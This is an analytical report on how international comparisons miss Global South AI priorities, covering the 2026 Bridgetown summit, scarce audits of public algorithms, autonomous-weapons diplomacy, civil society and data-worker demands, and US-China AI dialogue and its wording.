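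### The Bridgetown summit

Some governments in the Global South take frontier risk seriously. Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

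The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, an appeal to governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

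UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who co-hosted the summit, urged governments to begin talks on an AI risk management framework and develop it within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Gill had said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, but it would not oblige a company in California to let Barbadian officials test a model.

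At Bridgetown, the chip pools were partly a safety demand, though a coder might classify them as innovation. A ministry without computing power can't run its own tests on a model before a hospital uses it. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, so most low-income countries would have no such team to call if an AI agent attacked their banks.

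Mottley made the most specific demands. In an on-stage conversation, she agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency, and said the switch had to be a condition of the sale.

These two demands cover different dangers. A switch required by the sales contract would help if a model Barbados had bought malfunctioned in its customs office. It would do nothing against an agent running on servers in another country, and liability would matter in that case. A small state could plausibly get the switch by refusing to buy without it, though it would have more bargaining power if the whole Caribbean insisted on the same clause. Making a foreign company pay would be harder, since a Barbadian court would need a way to enforce its judgment abroad.

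Accounts of the summit differ in emphasis. Finland's transport ministry, whose minister attended, described the main message as human-centred development with more evenly shared benefits. The ministry also said the summit had heeded a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, included different details in its Chinese and English reports. In the Chinese report, Mottley says that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. In the English report, she says instead that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Only the English report mentions the chip pools and the appeal to keep frontier models under human control.

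The Chinese report omits Mottley's interest in frontier risk, while the English report omits her best argument for treating access as part of safety. Mottley's own language is English, so an editor or reporter must have left that argument out of the English report; it can't have been lost in translation.

### Systems that nobody has audited

Much of the AI that worries researchers in the Global South is already in use and isn't especially advanced. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked for independent audits of such systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade, and only ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. Another researcher had documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

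The audits that exist describe serious harms. Court-ordered experts in Buenos Aires found that a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. The city's courts declared the system unconstitutional. University researchers there found contaminated training data in a program that predicted teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta. In another Latin American country, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name, a system that scores 3.9 million children for risk turned out mainly to detect poverty.

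They repeatedly find that a system with high accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 children are in danger. A system correctly flags 90 of them and correctly clears 90 percent of the rest, so its developer can advertise 90 percent accuracy. But it also flags the other 10 percent of the 9,900 safe children, which is 990 children. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged children are in danger. If officials visit every flagged family, eleven out of twelve visits will be mistakes, and a system that is really detecting poverty will send most of those visits to poor families.

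The published record is also uneven. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three academic audits from South Asia all cover India, and all test commercial services such as face recognition rather than government systems. These figures use a strict definition of an audit, which excludes, for example, more than a dozen shorter reviews of public systems by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, and a study of tens of millions of Indian wage payments that broke down delays and rejections by caste.

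Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out audits, and their own work accounts for the largest share of what they found. They therefore have an interest in concluding that the world needs more audits. Their comparison with Britain, where a government study counted 524 suppliers of AI assurance, is also uneven because it compares firms with published audits. A fair comparison would count British audits by the same strict rule. Still, even if they missed half the existing audits, there would be fewer than forty for a majority of the world's population.

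They blame a lack of funding rather than a lack of skill. They argue that capacity develops when there is paid demand for it, and that no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent evaluation as a condition of its money. Brazil's figures support the view that the problem is priorities more than a lack of money. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which about $21 million, less than half a percent, goes to oversight and governance.

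Their own cases suggest that money isn't enough, though. Eticas completed its audit of the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the report has never been published. Amnesty International, which has far more money than most local groups, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and couldn't get access. A funder that paid for an audit without requiring access and publication might get a report that nobody else can read. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider publication more important than regulation in holding anyone to account.

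New AI safety institutes won't fill this gap under their present mandates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two Global South members, Kenya and Singapore, in an international network of eleven. They describe the institutes' work as testing frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A comparison based on whether a country has a safety institute would give Kenya credit for joining but wouldn't show that nobody had published an audit of any system used on Kenyans.

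### A treaty that civilian comparisons leave out

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the clearest example of a priority that comparisons leave out because of their scope rules. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which calls for a legally binding international agreement on such weapons. West African governments made the same call in a communiqué issued in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

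Both communiqués are available in English, so a lack of translation doesn't explain leaving them out of a comparison. The Latin American text also exists in Spanish, and ECOWAS, the West African bloc behind the second, works in English, French and Portuguese. Schwab and colleagues exclude defence instruments because states often keep them unpublished. That is a sensible reason to leave out military manuals, but it doesn't apply to a communiqué whose signatories want it widely read.

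The Bridgetown summit's agenda also excluded military uses of AI, but Guterres raised them anyway. He called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, repeated his support for a ban, and warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

Pakistan has pressed this issue at the UN for at least two years. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to the state news agency APP. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reported him as saying that autonomous munitions had reportedly been used in that year's clash between India and Pakistan, the first time nuclear-armed states had used them against each other. This is one side's account, but it explains why Pakistan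 sees the danger as immediate.

Pakistan returned to the subject at the Security Council in late November 2026. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that its envoy wanted decisions about nuclear weapons to remain strictly under human control and warned that current wars are being used to test AI-enabled targeting. In the undated *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (Permanent Mission of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva), the country's diplomats ask whether humans will keep hold of the "off switch".

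That question closely resembles the one frontier AI researchers ask about loss of control. Researchers would conclude that Pakistan cares mostly about access to technology if they read only its civilian documents, and that it is preoccupied with machines escaping human command if they read only its disarmament statements. In a September 2026 speech, Dar both called for human control over AI and warned against exclusion from it, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

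India disagrees with Pakistan about a treaty, and was one of only four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023. At the Security Council debate where Asif called for prohibition, India's representative began with AI's potential for economic growth, then turned to standards that address risks, promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*).

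Regional texts can also go out of date. Argentina changed government ten months after the Costa Rica meeting, and Milei's 2026 speech shows how far its approach to regulation has moved. The Belén Communiqué is good evidence of what the region's governments agreed on in early 2023, but a researcher who wants to know Argentina's current position on weapons would need a newer statement.

### How much language explains

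The audit count is a rough test of whether language is the main reason for the missing evidence. If it were, English-speaking Africa and the Caribbean should have a fuller record than Latin America, but their record is thinner. Brazil, Argentina and Chile all have published audits or assessments by independent reviewers, while the search found no full audit from Kenya, Nigeria or Barbados. Eticas has worked in Latin America for years and may know the region better, which would exaggerate the difference. But even that would be due to where auditors have contacts and clients rather than which languages they can read.

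Language does matter within Africa. DR Congo's statement to the General Assembly is in French, so a study that covers the same languages as Silva's might miss it.

The five English-speaking countries have different problems. India is well represented in the Igarapé Institute's database, and its priorities are more likely to be misclassified than missing. It hosted the February 2026 AI summit, the first in a developing country. The summit's declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for social and economic benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. A coder could reasonably classify that statement as either safety or development.

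Nigeria barely appears in the same database even though its parliament works in English, so a lack of attention probably explains more of its absence than language does. Kenya is better covered in recent comparisons because researchers such as Schwab and colleagues went looking for it. Pakistan made its most distinctive demands in speeches about weapons, which a collection of civilian laws and strategies excludes both because they are speeches and because they concern weapons.

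Staff and money are likely to matter most for Barbados. Small states can share the work, and Caribbean ministers endorsed a regional AI policy roadmap on 18 June 2026, according to a statement from a parliamentary workshop (English text in CPA UK's *caribbean ai workshop outcome statements*). But a dataset organised by country may have no row for a regional roadmap, and would then show Barbados as having done nothing.

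Researchers could measure these causes separately by having local experts list every AI policy document in a few countries, then checking how many of those documents an international database contains. The numbers below are invented.

| Country | Documents that exist | In the database | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, English-speaking | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Poorer, English-speaking | 20 | 10 | 50% |
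| Poorer, French-speaking | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The drop from 80 to 50 percent can't come from language, because both countries publish in English. It would show how much less attention the database's makers gave the poorer country, or how much harder its websites are to search. The further drop to 20 percent would mostly reflect language, provided the two poorer countries were otherwise similar. Neighbouring Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire might make a reasonable pair.

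Wealth would mainly affect the first column, where the rich country has three times as many documents to find. Even a perfect multilingual search would find 60 documents from the rich country and only 20 from the French-speaking one. That gap wouldn't be an error in the database, and only the French-speaking country's government could say whether it had more to write down.

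## What civil society, companies and other non-state actors ask for

Groups such as trade unions and village councils can have firm views about AI, but they cannot pass laws or adopt national strategies, so comparisons of those documents exclude them no matter how many languages the researchers read. They can appear only in comparisons that also accept principles, guidelines or statements, where most non-state texts come from large companies and Western institutes.

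### Who writes the documents that comparisons include

Companies issued 19 of the 84 ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected in 2019, or 22.6 percent, slightly more than government agencies (18). Non-profit organisations issued seven. The only trade union entry is from the international federation UNI Global Union. Microsoft, IBM and Intel have two entries each, and AI Now, an American research institute, has three. Sony seems to be the only company on the list from outside Europe and the United States. No issuer is an Indigenous or religious organisation, and the breakdown of issuers has no category for either.

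*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents that were in English or had a good enough translation. Public bodies wrote 48 percent of them, NGOs 29 percent and companies 23 percent. The NGO category includes universities and professional associations, so 29 percent overstates the share from NGOs in the usual sense. Finer categories such as trade unions were less reliable to code, so the figures can't show how many of the 32 NGO documents came from workers. The study also excluded documents with a broader focus than AI, such as data ethics, which could rule out an Indigenous declaration about data. It excluded documents with a narrower focus too, which could rule out a list of demands from content moderators.

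The mix of authors affects which concerns look common. The average company document covered 12 of 25 ethics topics, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for public bodies. Companies leaned towards problems with a plausible technical fix, such as bias, while governments gave more attention to unemployment and economic growth. NGOs raised accountability and misinformation more than companies did. Document length explains part of the gap in coverage, since company documents averaged 14 pages and NGO documents 46. Companies discussed the topics they covered in roughly the same depth as everyone else.

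*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 200 guidelines by a mostly Brazilian team, covered more languages and found a similar balance. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* lists Portuguese and Spanish among the review's five languages. Governments and companies supplied almost half of the documents, in equal parts, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared with 44 percent of Jobin and colleagues' list. The two collections probably share many documents, but including Portuguese and Spanish doesn't seem to have added many more from charities or unions. All three collections end before seventeen Chinese companies signed their safety commitments in December 2024.

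The Global Index on Responsible AI is an exception because it scores civil society engagement as one of its three pillars. The EU-Africa Chamber reports that only 36 of the 135 countries in the index's second edition had working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance.

### What two Southern coalitions asked of the UN

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published a list of demands, their *Joint statement* (2026), three days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Forum describes itself as 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance has 26 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

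CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights group that belongs to the Alliance, reproduces the full text. It contains five demands:

- **End "AI extractivism".** Developers should follow the precautionary principle, which means holding back when serious harm is possible, even before anyone has proved it.
- **Share responsibility unequally.** The coalitions borrow the idea of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations and want international commitments to pay for locally led AI in the South.
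- **Hold companies to account.** They want a global moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights. Their examples are spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. They also want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would bind transnational corporations.
- **Let communities govern data.** This would cover the reuse of non-personal data as well as personal data.
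- **Build public computing power.** A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would give researchers from developing countries access to computers.

The moratorium and the computing centre are specific enough for a government to accept or reject, but it could endorse an end to extractivism without changing anything. The statement gives no source for its claim that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of AI data centre capacity. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) adds a RAND estimate that American models received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 percent. This estimate supports the complaint about concentration, but it measures chatbot use rather than data centre capacity.

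The coalitions blame American and Chinese companies alike, so a comparison that asked whether the Global South sides with Washington or Beijing couldn't classify them. The statement doesn't mention loss of control or biological weapons, but at the end of July both coalitions joined three others in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which calls for prohibitions or moratoria on a longer list of systems, including AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The five coalitions also call deepfake sexual abuse and gendered disinformation "safety failures in their own right", though few frontier-risk comparisons would count them as safety issues.

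The full text of the joint statement can be downloaded in English, so language can't explain why anyone would miss it. A Spanish position paper from July 2026, available through the ethics network Globethics (2026), has a rather different tone. It lists Latin America's renewable energy among the strengths that could turn AI's promise into development, whereas the joint statement lists energy among the things the AI economy takes from the South. The two positions are compatible if the region gets a good price for its electricity, but someone who read only the English text would learn mainly about what the AI economy takes.

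### Submissions on languages and youth

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative also sent the UN dialogue a submission on linguistic diversity, which CADE summarises in *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*. The two groups argue that most languages lack good data, and that developers fill the gap with synthetic or machine-translated text that can introduce errors into health care and public services. Tests designed for English may then miss failures in a model's safeguards. The groups want open models and datasets for specific languages, shared collections of multilingual tests, a bigger role for local experts, and steady funding for regional research networks.

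These proposals are practical, and the findings on sycophancy in Khmer and other low-resource languages support them. But both organisations are American, so a database that recorded the submission as "civil society" would add to the Western share of non-state texts, even though the submission is about non-Western languages.

Another submission, from the Tech Global Institute, asks people not to regard policies from Latin America, Africa and Asia as secondary adaptations of European or American models, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. Silva's similarity scores, which measure how close other countries' policies are to the EU's, can make them look that way.

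The youth organisation Encode Justice addressed a different meeting, the February 2025 summit in Paris. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, argue that weak rules in one region endanger others. They compare AI with the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, until governments agreed the Basel Convention. They set five objectives:

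1. AI safety institutes in the Global South, with a feasibility study within six months
2. A global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons
3. Guidelines for using AI in development projects
4. Human rights impact assessments before systems go into use
5. Tests for language and cultural bias

The second objective is weaker than its title suggests. It sets deadlines of four months for a first technical workshop and a year for a research report, which might eventually support a moratorium. The joint statement calls for an urgent moratorium. Podar and colleagues worry that countries with armed conflicts and fragile institutions will become testing grounds for unreliable weapons. Their youth group also lists the spread of "non-state actors" among the dangers, using the term to mean armed groups rather than organizations like itself.

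The report quotes the principle "nothing about us without us", but addresses its recommendations to governments in the Global North. One recommendation is that Northern military and AI safety experts simulate the use of autonomous weapons in Southern settings and share the findings with policymakers. It doesn't call for anyone from those places to take part.

Podar and colleagues' report and the coalitions' joint statement both oppose autonomous weapons and call for more capacity in the South. The report discusses safety institutes, red teaming and safety audits, while the statement discusses trade, taxes and corporate impunity, so a search for "AI safety" would easily find the report but could miss the statement.

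### Data workers, Indigenous peoples and the Vatican

People who label training data and moderate content have some of the most concrete demands. *We're the unseen force behind AI*, a February 2025 text from UNI Global Union, reports that African Tech Workers Rising wants living wages, safe working conditions and union representation. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook moderator from Kenya, describes such workers as "on the front lines of keeping technology safe". If she is right, their working conditions could affect other people's safety, since an exhausted moderator is more likely to miss things. A researcher coding these demands by topic would almost certainly classify them as labour rather than safety.

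*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study carried out with a moderators' union, found content moderation work in 43 of 55 African countries, involving 17 major firms whose clients are mostly North American and European. In June 2026, seven African labour organisations demanded a binding international convention at the International Labour Conference in Geneva, according to HapaKenya (2026). They included groups representing data labellers and content moderators, according to The Standard (2026).

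Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. The last demand bears directly on missing documents, because workers who could be sued for describing their jobs won't publish much about them, even with more translators or bigger grants.

Indigenous demands often reach international readers through UN documents. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025) drafted a study of Indigenous peoples' right to data, including their right to give or refuse consent and their control over data about them. The Spanish summary of the draft mentions AI, but the summary of the final version, *Derecho de los Pueblos Indígenas a los datos* (2025), mentions only the right to data and how data is collected and broken down. Someone searching titles and summaries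 for AI would therefore find only the draft. The study also doesn't replace what Indigenous organisations write themselves, because the Mechanism is a panel of experts.

In a related note, UN DESA (2025) warns that facial recognition may misidentify and profile Indigenous people more often, and that data centres need large amounts of electricity.

The Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note on AI, in January 2025. It repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, on the grounds that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Podar and colleagues object partly because the weapons are unreliable. That argument would weaken if the weapons became accurate, but the Vatican's would still apply.

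| Text or group | Harm named | Remedy sought | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Corporate control; extraction of labour, resources and data | Moratorium on high-risk systems; binding treaty; public computing | English |
| Submission on linguistic diversity | Unreliable systems and untested safeguards outside English | Local datasets and experts; shared tests; funding | English |
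| Podar and colleagues | Weak institutions; autonomous weapons; cultural bias | Safety institutes; moratorium; impact assessments | English |
| UNI Global Union | Low pay and unsafe work behind AI | Living wages; safe conditions; union representation | English |
| UN Expert Mechanism | Use of Indigenous data without consent | Consent and control over data | UN languages |
| *Antiqua et nova* | Machines that decide to kill | Ban on use; human responsibility | Several languages |

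English dominates the last column partly because these groups were addressing international meetings. A Kenyan union talking to its members in Swahili, or a Mexican community making decisions in Zapotec, may have different priorities.

### Does adding a language include its speakers?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that AI works badly in too many languages, but they disagree about how to fix it. UN Geneva's *Mind your language* (2025) reports that Google has added over 110 languages to its translation service. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* describes a plan to serve a billion people by covering 50 of the most widely spoken African languages. The plan's supporters argue that companies will invest in English and Mandarin without outside funding, so governments and charities have to pay for smaller languages.

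Olofsson calls this approach a "dataset fallacy", because people can supply data without having any say in how a company collects, labels or uses it. She prefers Masakhane's approach, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers who want communities to keep ownership of their language data. Global Issues' *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025) describes the problem more sharply as "extraction in digital form". It says researchers found over 1,800 training datasets with Indigenous cultural content, most without evidence of consent, but the number is hard to rely on because the article doesn't name the researchers.

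The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has turned the principle into a licence that lets outsiders use its language data only if they respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for something similar on a larger scale, with "social licensing" and data stewardship led by communities.

Both sides have a point, and either choice can harm a community. If the community withholds its recordings, its members may keep getting worse medical advice from chatbots than English speakers do. If a company takes the recordings without asking, the advice may improve, but the community can't stop the same data from being used in a surveillance product.

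Consent is also easier to organise for some languages than for others. A Māori broadcaster can plausibly set terms for recordings its own community donated. But nobody can sign on behalf of everyone who speaks Hausa or Swahili, and requiring such a signature would either block all work on the language or let whoever claimed to represent its speakers decide. For large languages, it seems more workable to ask the people who made the recordings or wrote the texts.

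Safety testing needs much less data than training does. The Albanian test, for example, has fewer than 3,000 prompts. A community could release a test like that while keeping its stories and recordings out of training data. A regulator could use the test to see where a model is dangerous, though it wouldn't make the model fluent.

### Who speaks for whom

Governments can object that nobody elected any of these groups, that some depend on foreign money, and that they may not speak for the people they name. The coalitions end their joint statement by invoking "the people of the South", although Argentina's elected president opposes regulating AI in advance. Podar and colleagues present themselves as youth representatives from the Global South, but two of the eleven authors belong to Encode's American branch. APC, a member of the Global Digital Justice Forum, describes the Forum as Southern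 groups and "their allies in the Global North".

Money and invitations come from abroad too. Kenyan and German data workers drew up joint demands at a meeting that two NGOs organised with Germany's development agency, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. For India's AI summit in February 2026, the Global Network Initiative itself chose the 52 civil society leaders it supported, mostly from the Global Majority.

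The groups can reply that they want to be heard but aren't asking for a veto. In an earlier submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum accepted that governments have a legitimate role in making digital policy. It rejected an "equal footing" for all participants because this had entrenched corporate power. Officials also routinely consult companies, which are unelected too. Some governments at the UN weren't freely elected either, and an elected one can still ignore an Indigenous minority or workers whose jobs it wants to keep.

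This reply works better for facts than for preferences. If a moderator reports that her employer provides no counselling, others can check whether it's true, so she needs no mandate and it doesn't matter who paid for her flight. But when a coalition says the South wants a moratorium on facial recognition, it is making a claim about billions of people, which 71 member organisations can't establish. The actual number may be lower than 71, since some groups could belong to both coalitions.

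Some groups have better evidence that they represent the people they speak for. Duke Science and Society's *150 African Workers for ChatGPT, TikTok and Facebook Vote to Unionize* reports that more than 150 workers in Nairobi pledged in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. The union has since struggled to register in Kenya, so a researcher who accepted only registered unions would exclude it, even though the workers' vote is better evidence of a mandate than most NGOs can offer.

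A vote still doesn't show what non-members think. Suppose a country has 10,000 moderators and 300 of them vote on a union's demands, with 240 in favour. The union has 80 percent support among voters and a clear mandate to negotiate for them, but only 2.4 percent of the workforce has voted yes. A random survey of 400 moderators would better measure what the workforce wants, though it wouldn't give anyone the authority to negotiate.

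Groups could provide most of the useful evidence by attaching to each statement a page listing who drafted it, which members approved it and how, which languages the draft circulated in, who paid, and whether anyone dissented. A comparison could record the answers next to the text. It should also record where the text first appeared, because APC and CIPESA both posted the joint statement on their own sites, and a database could otherwise count it twice.

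## What the gaps cost in international negotiations

A government that overlooks another country's priorities could misunderstand what that country wants from negotiations. It might then send delegates who can't discuss the issues the other side came to raise. The two delegations might sign a text whose terms they understand differently, or one government might propose something the others would never accept.

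Each of these steps is plausible, but one doesn't necessarily lead to the next. The State Department's mistranslation of Xi in 2020 spread among American scholars and former officials, yet nobody has traced a negotiating decision to it. Large governments have embassies, interpreters and intelligence services, so they probably depend less on published comparisons than a Caribbean ministry does. The talks between the United States and China since 2024 are a good test because both governments have published accounts of the main meetings.

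### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that each side expected a different conversation. In Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips.

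The delegations seem clearly mismatched. A specialist in testing models can't lift an export control, and a diplomat sent to discuss chips may have little to say about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Singer works at an American think tank, though, and the Chinese participants might describe their purpose differently.

It's less clear that better preparation would have saved the talks. According to Singer, the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and he thinks it should do so again. The United States therefore understood what China wanted and was unwilling to provide it. Better preparation could have helped the two sides agree on an agenda or match their technical experts with each other, but China still wouldn't have got the chips.

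In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, whereas Singer thinks the talks achieved no meaningful progress. The leaders could also have reached it through other channels in the six months after the talks. They didn't need much trust to agree. At the same meeting Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

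The nuclear understanding also leaves much unsettled. Under it, both militaries can presumably use AI to detect missiles and sort warnings as long as a person makes the final decision. But a president who has only a few minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system may have only nominal control. According to aisafetychina's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on "red lines".

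### A dialogue with two names

Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", presumably criminals and terrorists.

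Some Chinese experts shared this concern. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned that AI could give non-state actors new ways to carry out cyber and biological attacks. She also worried that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Sun's longer list included deepfakes, employment and climate change.

Agreement about the threat doesn't extend to the remedy. The most direct way to keep powerful models from criminals is to restrict open models, which several leading Chinese companies release. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, but cautioned that security shouldn't become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She added that China wouldn't accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. An American official who searched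 Chinese writing only for shared fears would find many, but could still be surprised when Beijing rejected the remedy.

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but about 18 weeks passed before officials discussed AI, during trade consultations in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the trade talks, met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours.

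Both sides sent economic officials this time, which removed the mismatch of 2024. The foreign ministry's role seems to have shrunk. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokesperson when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and she suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wall Street News' *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). But matching delegations may still lack the right people. Trade negotiators can discuss chips, though they need specialists to discuss how to test a model. Singer recommends that Washington involve the companies that build the models.

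Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Soon afterwards, both governments published what they had agreed. The table compares the Chinese government's English text, from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

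| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". A reader who took the American text literally would conclude that the two countries had agreed to discuss a technology that doesn't exist yet. Searching its AI clause for "artificial intelligence" would also turn up nothing, even though the original is in English.

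The governments also seem to disagree about whether they settled on the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) shows that the Chinese government kept "AI" in its English text and 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for it, in its Chinese text. When Bessent used the American term in a November speech, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) put the Chinese translation in quotation marks.

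The different names have probably done little harm so far, because officials on both sides know what the other means. They may have helped, since each government could publish the agreement using the wording it preferred. The wording also varies within China's reports. About four and a half hours before the full text appeared, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a channel for "AI-related incidents", a phrase that could cover more than "AI incidents". However, two translations from one agency on a busy day are weak evidence of a disagreement about scope.

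### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Each government described what it wanted from the November talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

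Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, discussed the agenda for the November AI dialogue between China and the US with people close to the Chinese negotiators. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes three aims. The two governments should first settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They should then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if somebody doesn't report. Finally, they should make room for other countries' views.

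These agendas are much closer to each other than the ones the delegations brought to Geneva. Both include incidents, and discussing how to test models would soon require discussing which risks to test for. Only the Chinese list mentions other countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

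Xinhua's account, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains no such agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". China may not regard the point about military decisions as an agreement, or it may have preferred not to publicise one.

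Bessent's own description also varied within a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that a "major military operation" should not be launched without a human. A drone that selected and destroyed a truck without human approval would break an agreement covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major operations. The stricter version would come close to what Latin American and West African governments want from a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the looser one would hardly affect such weapons.

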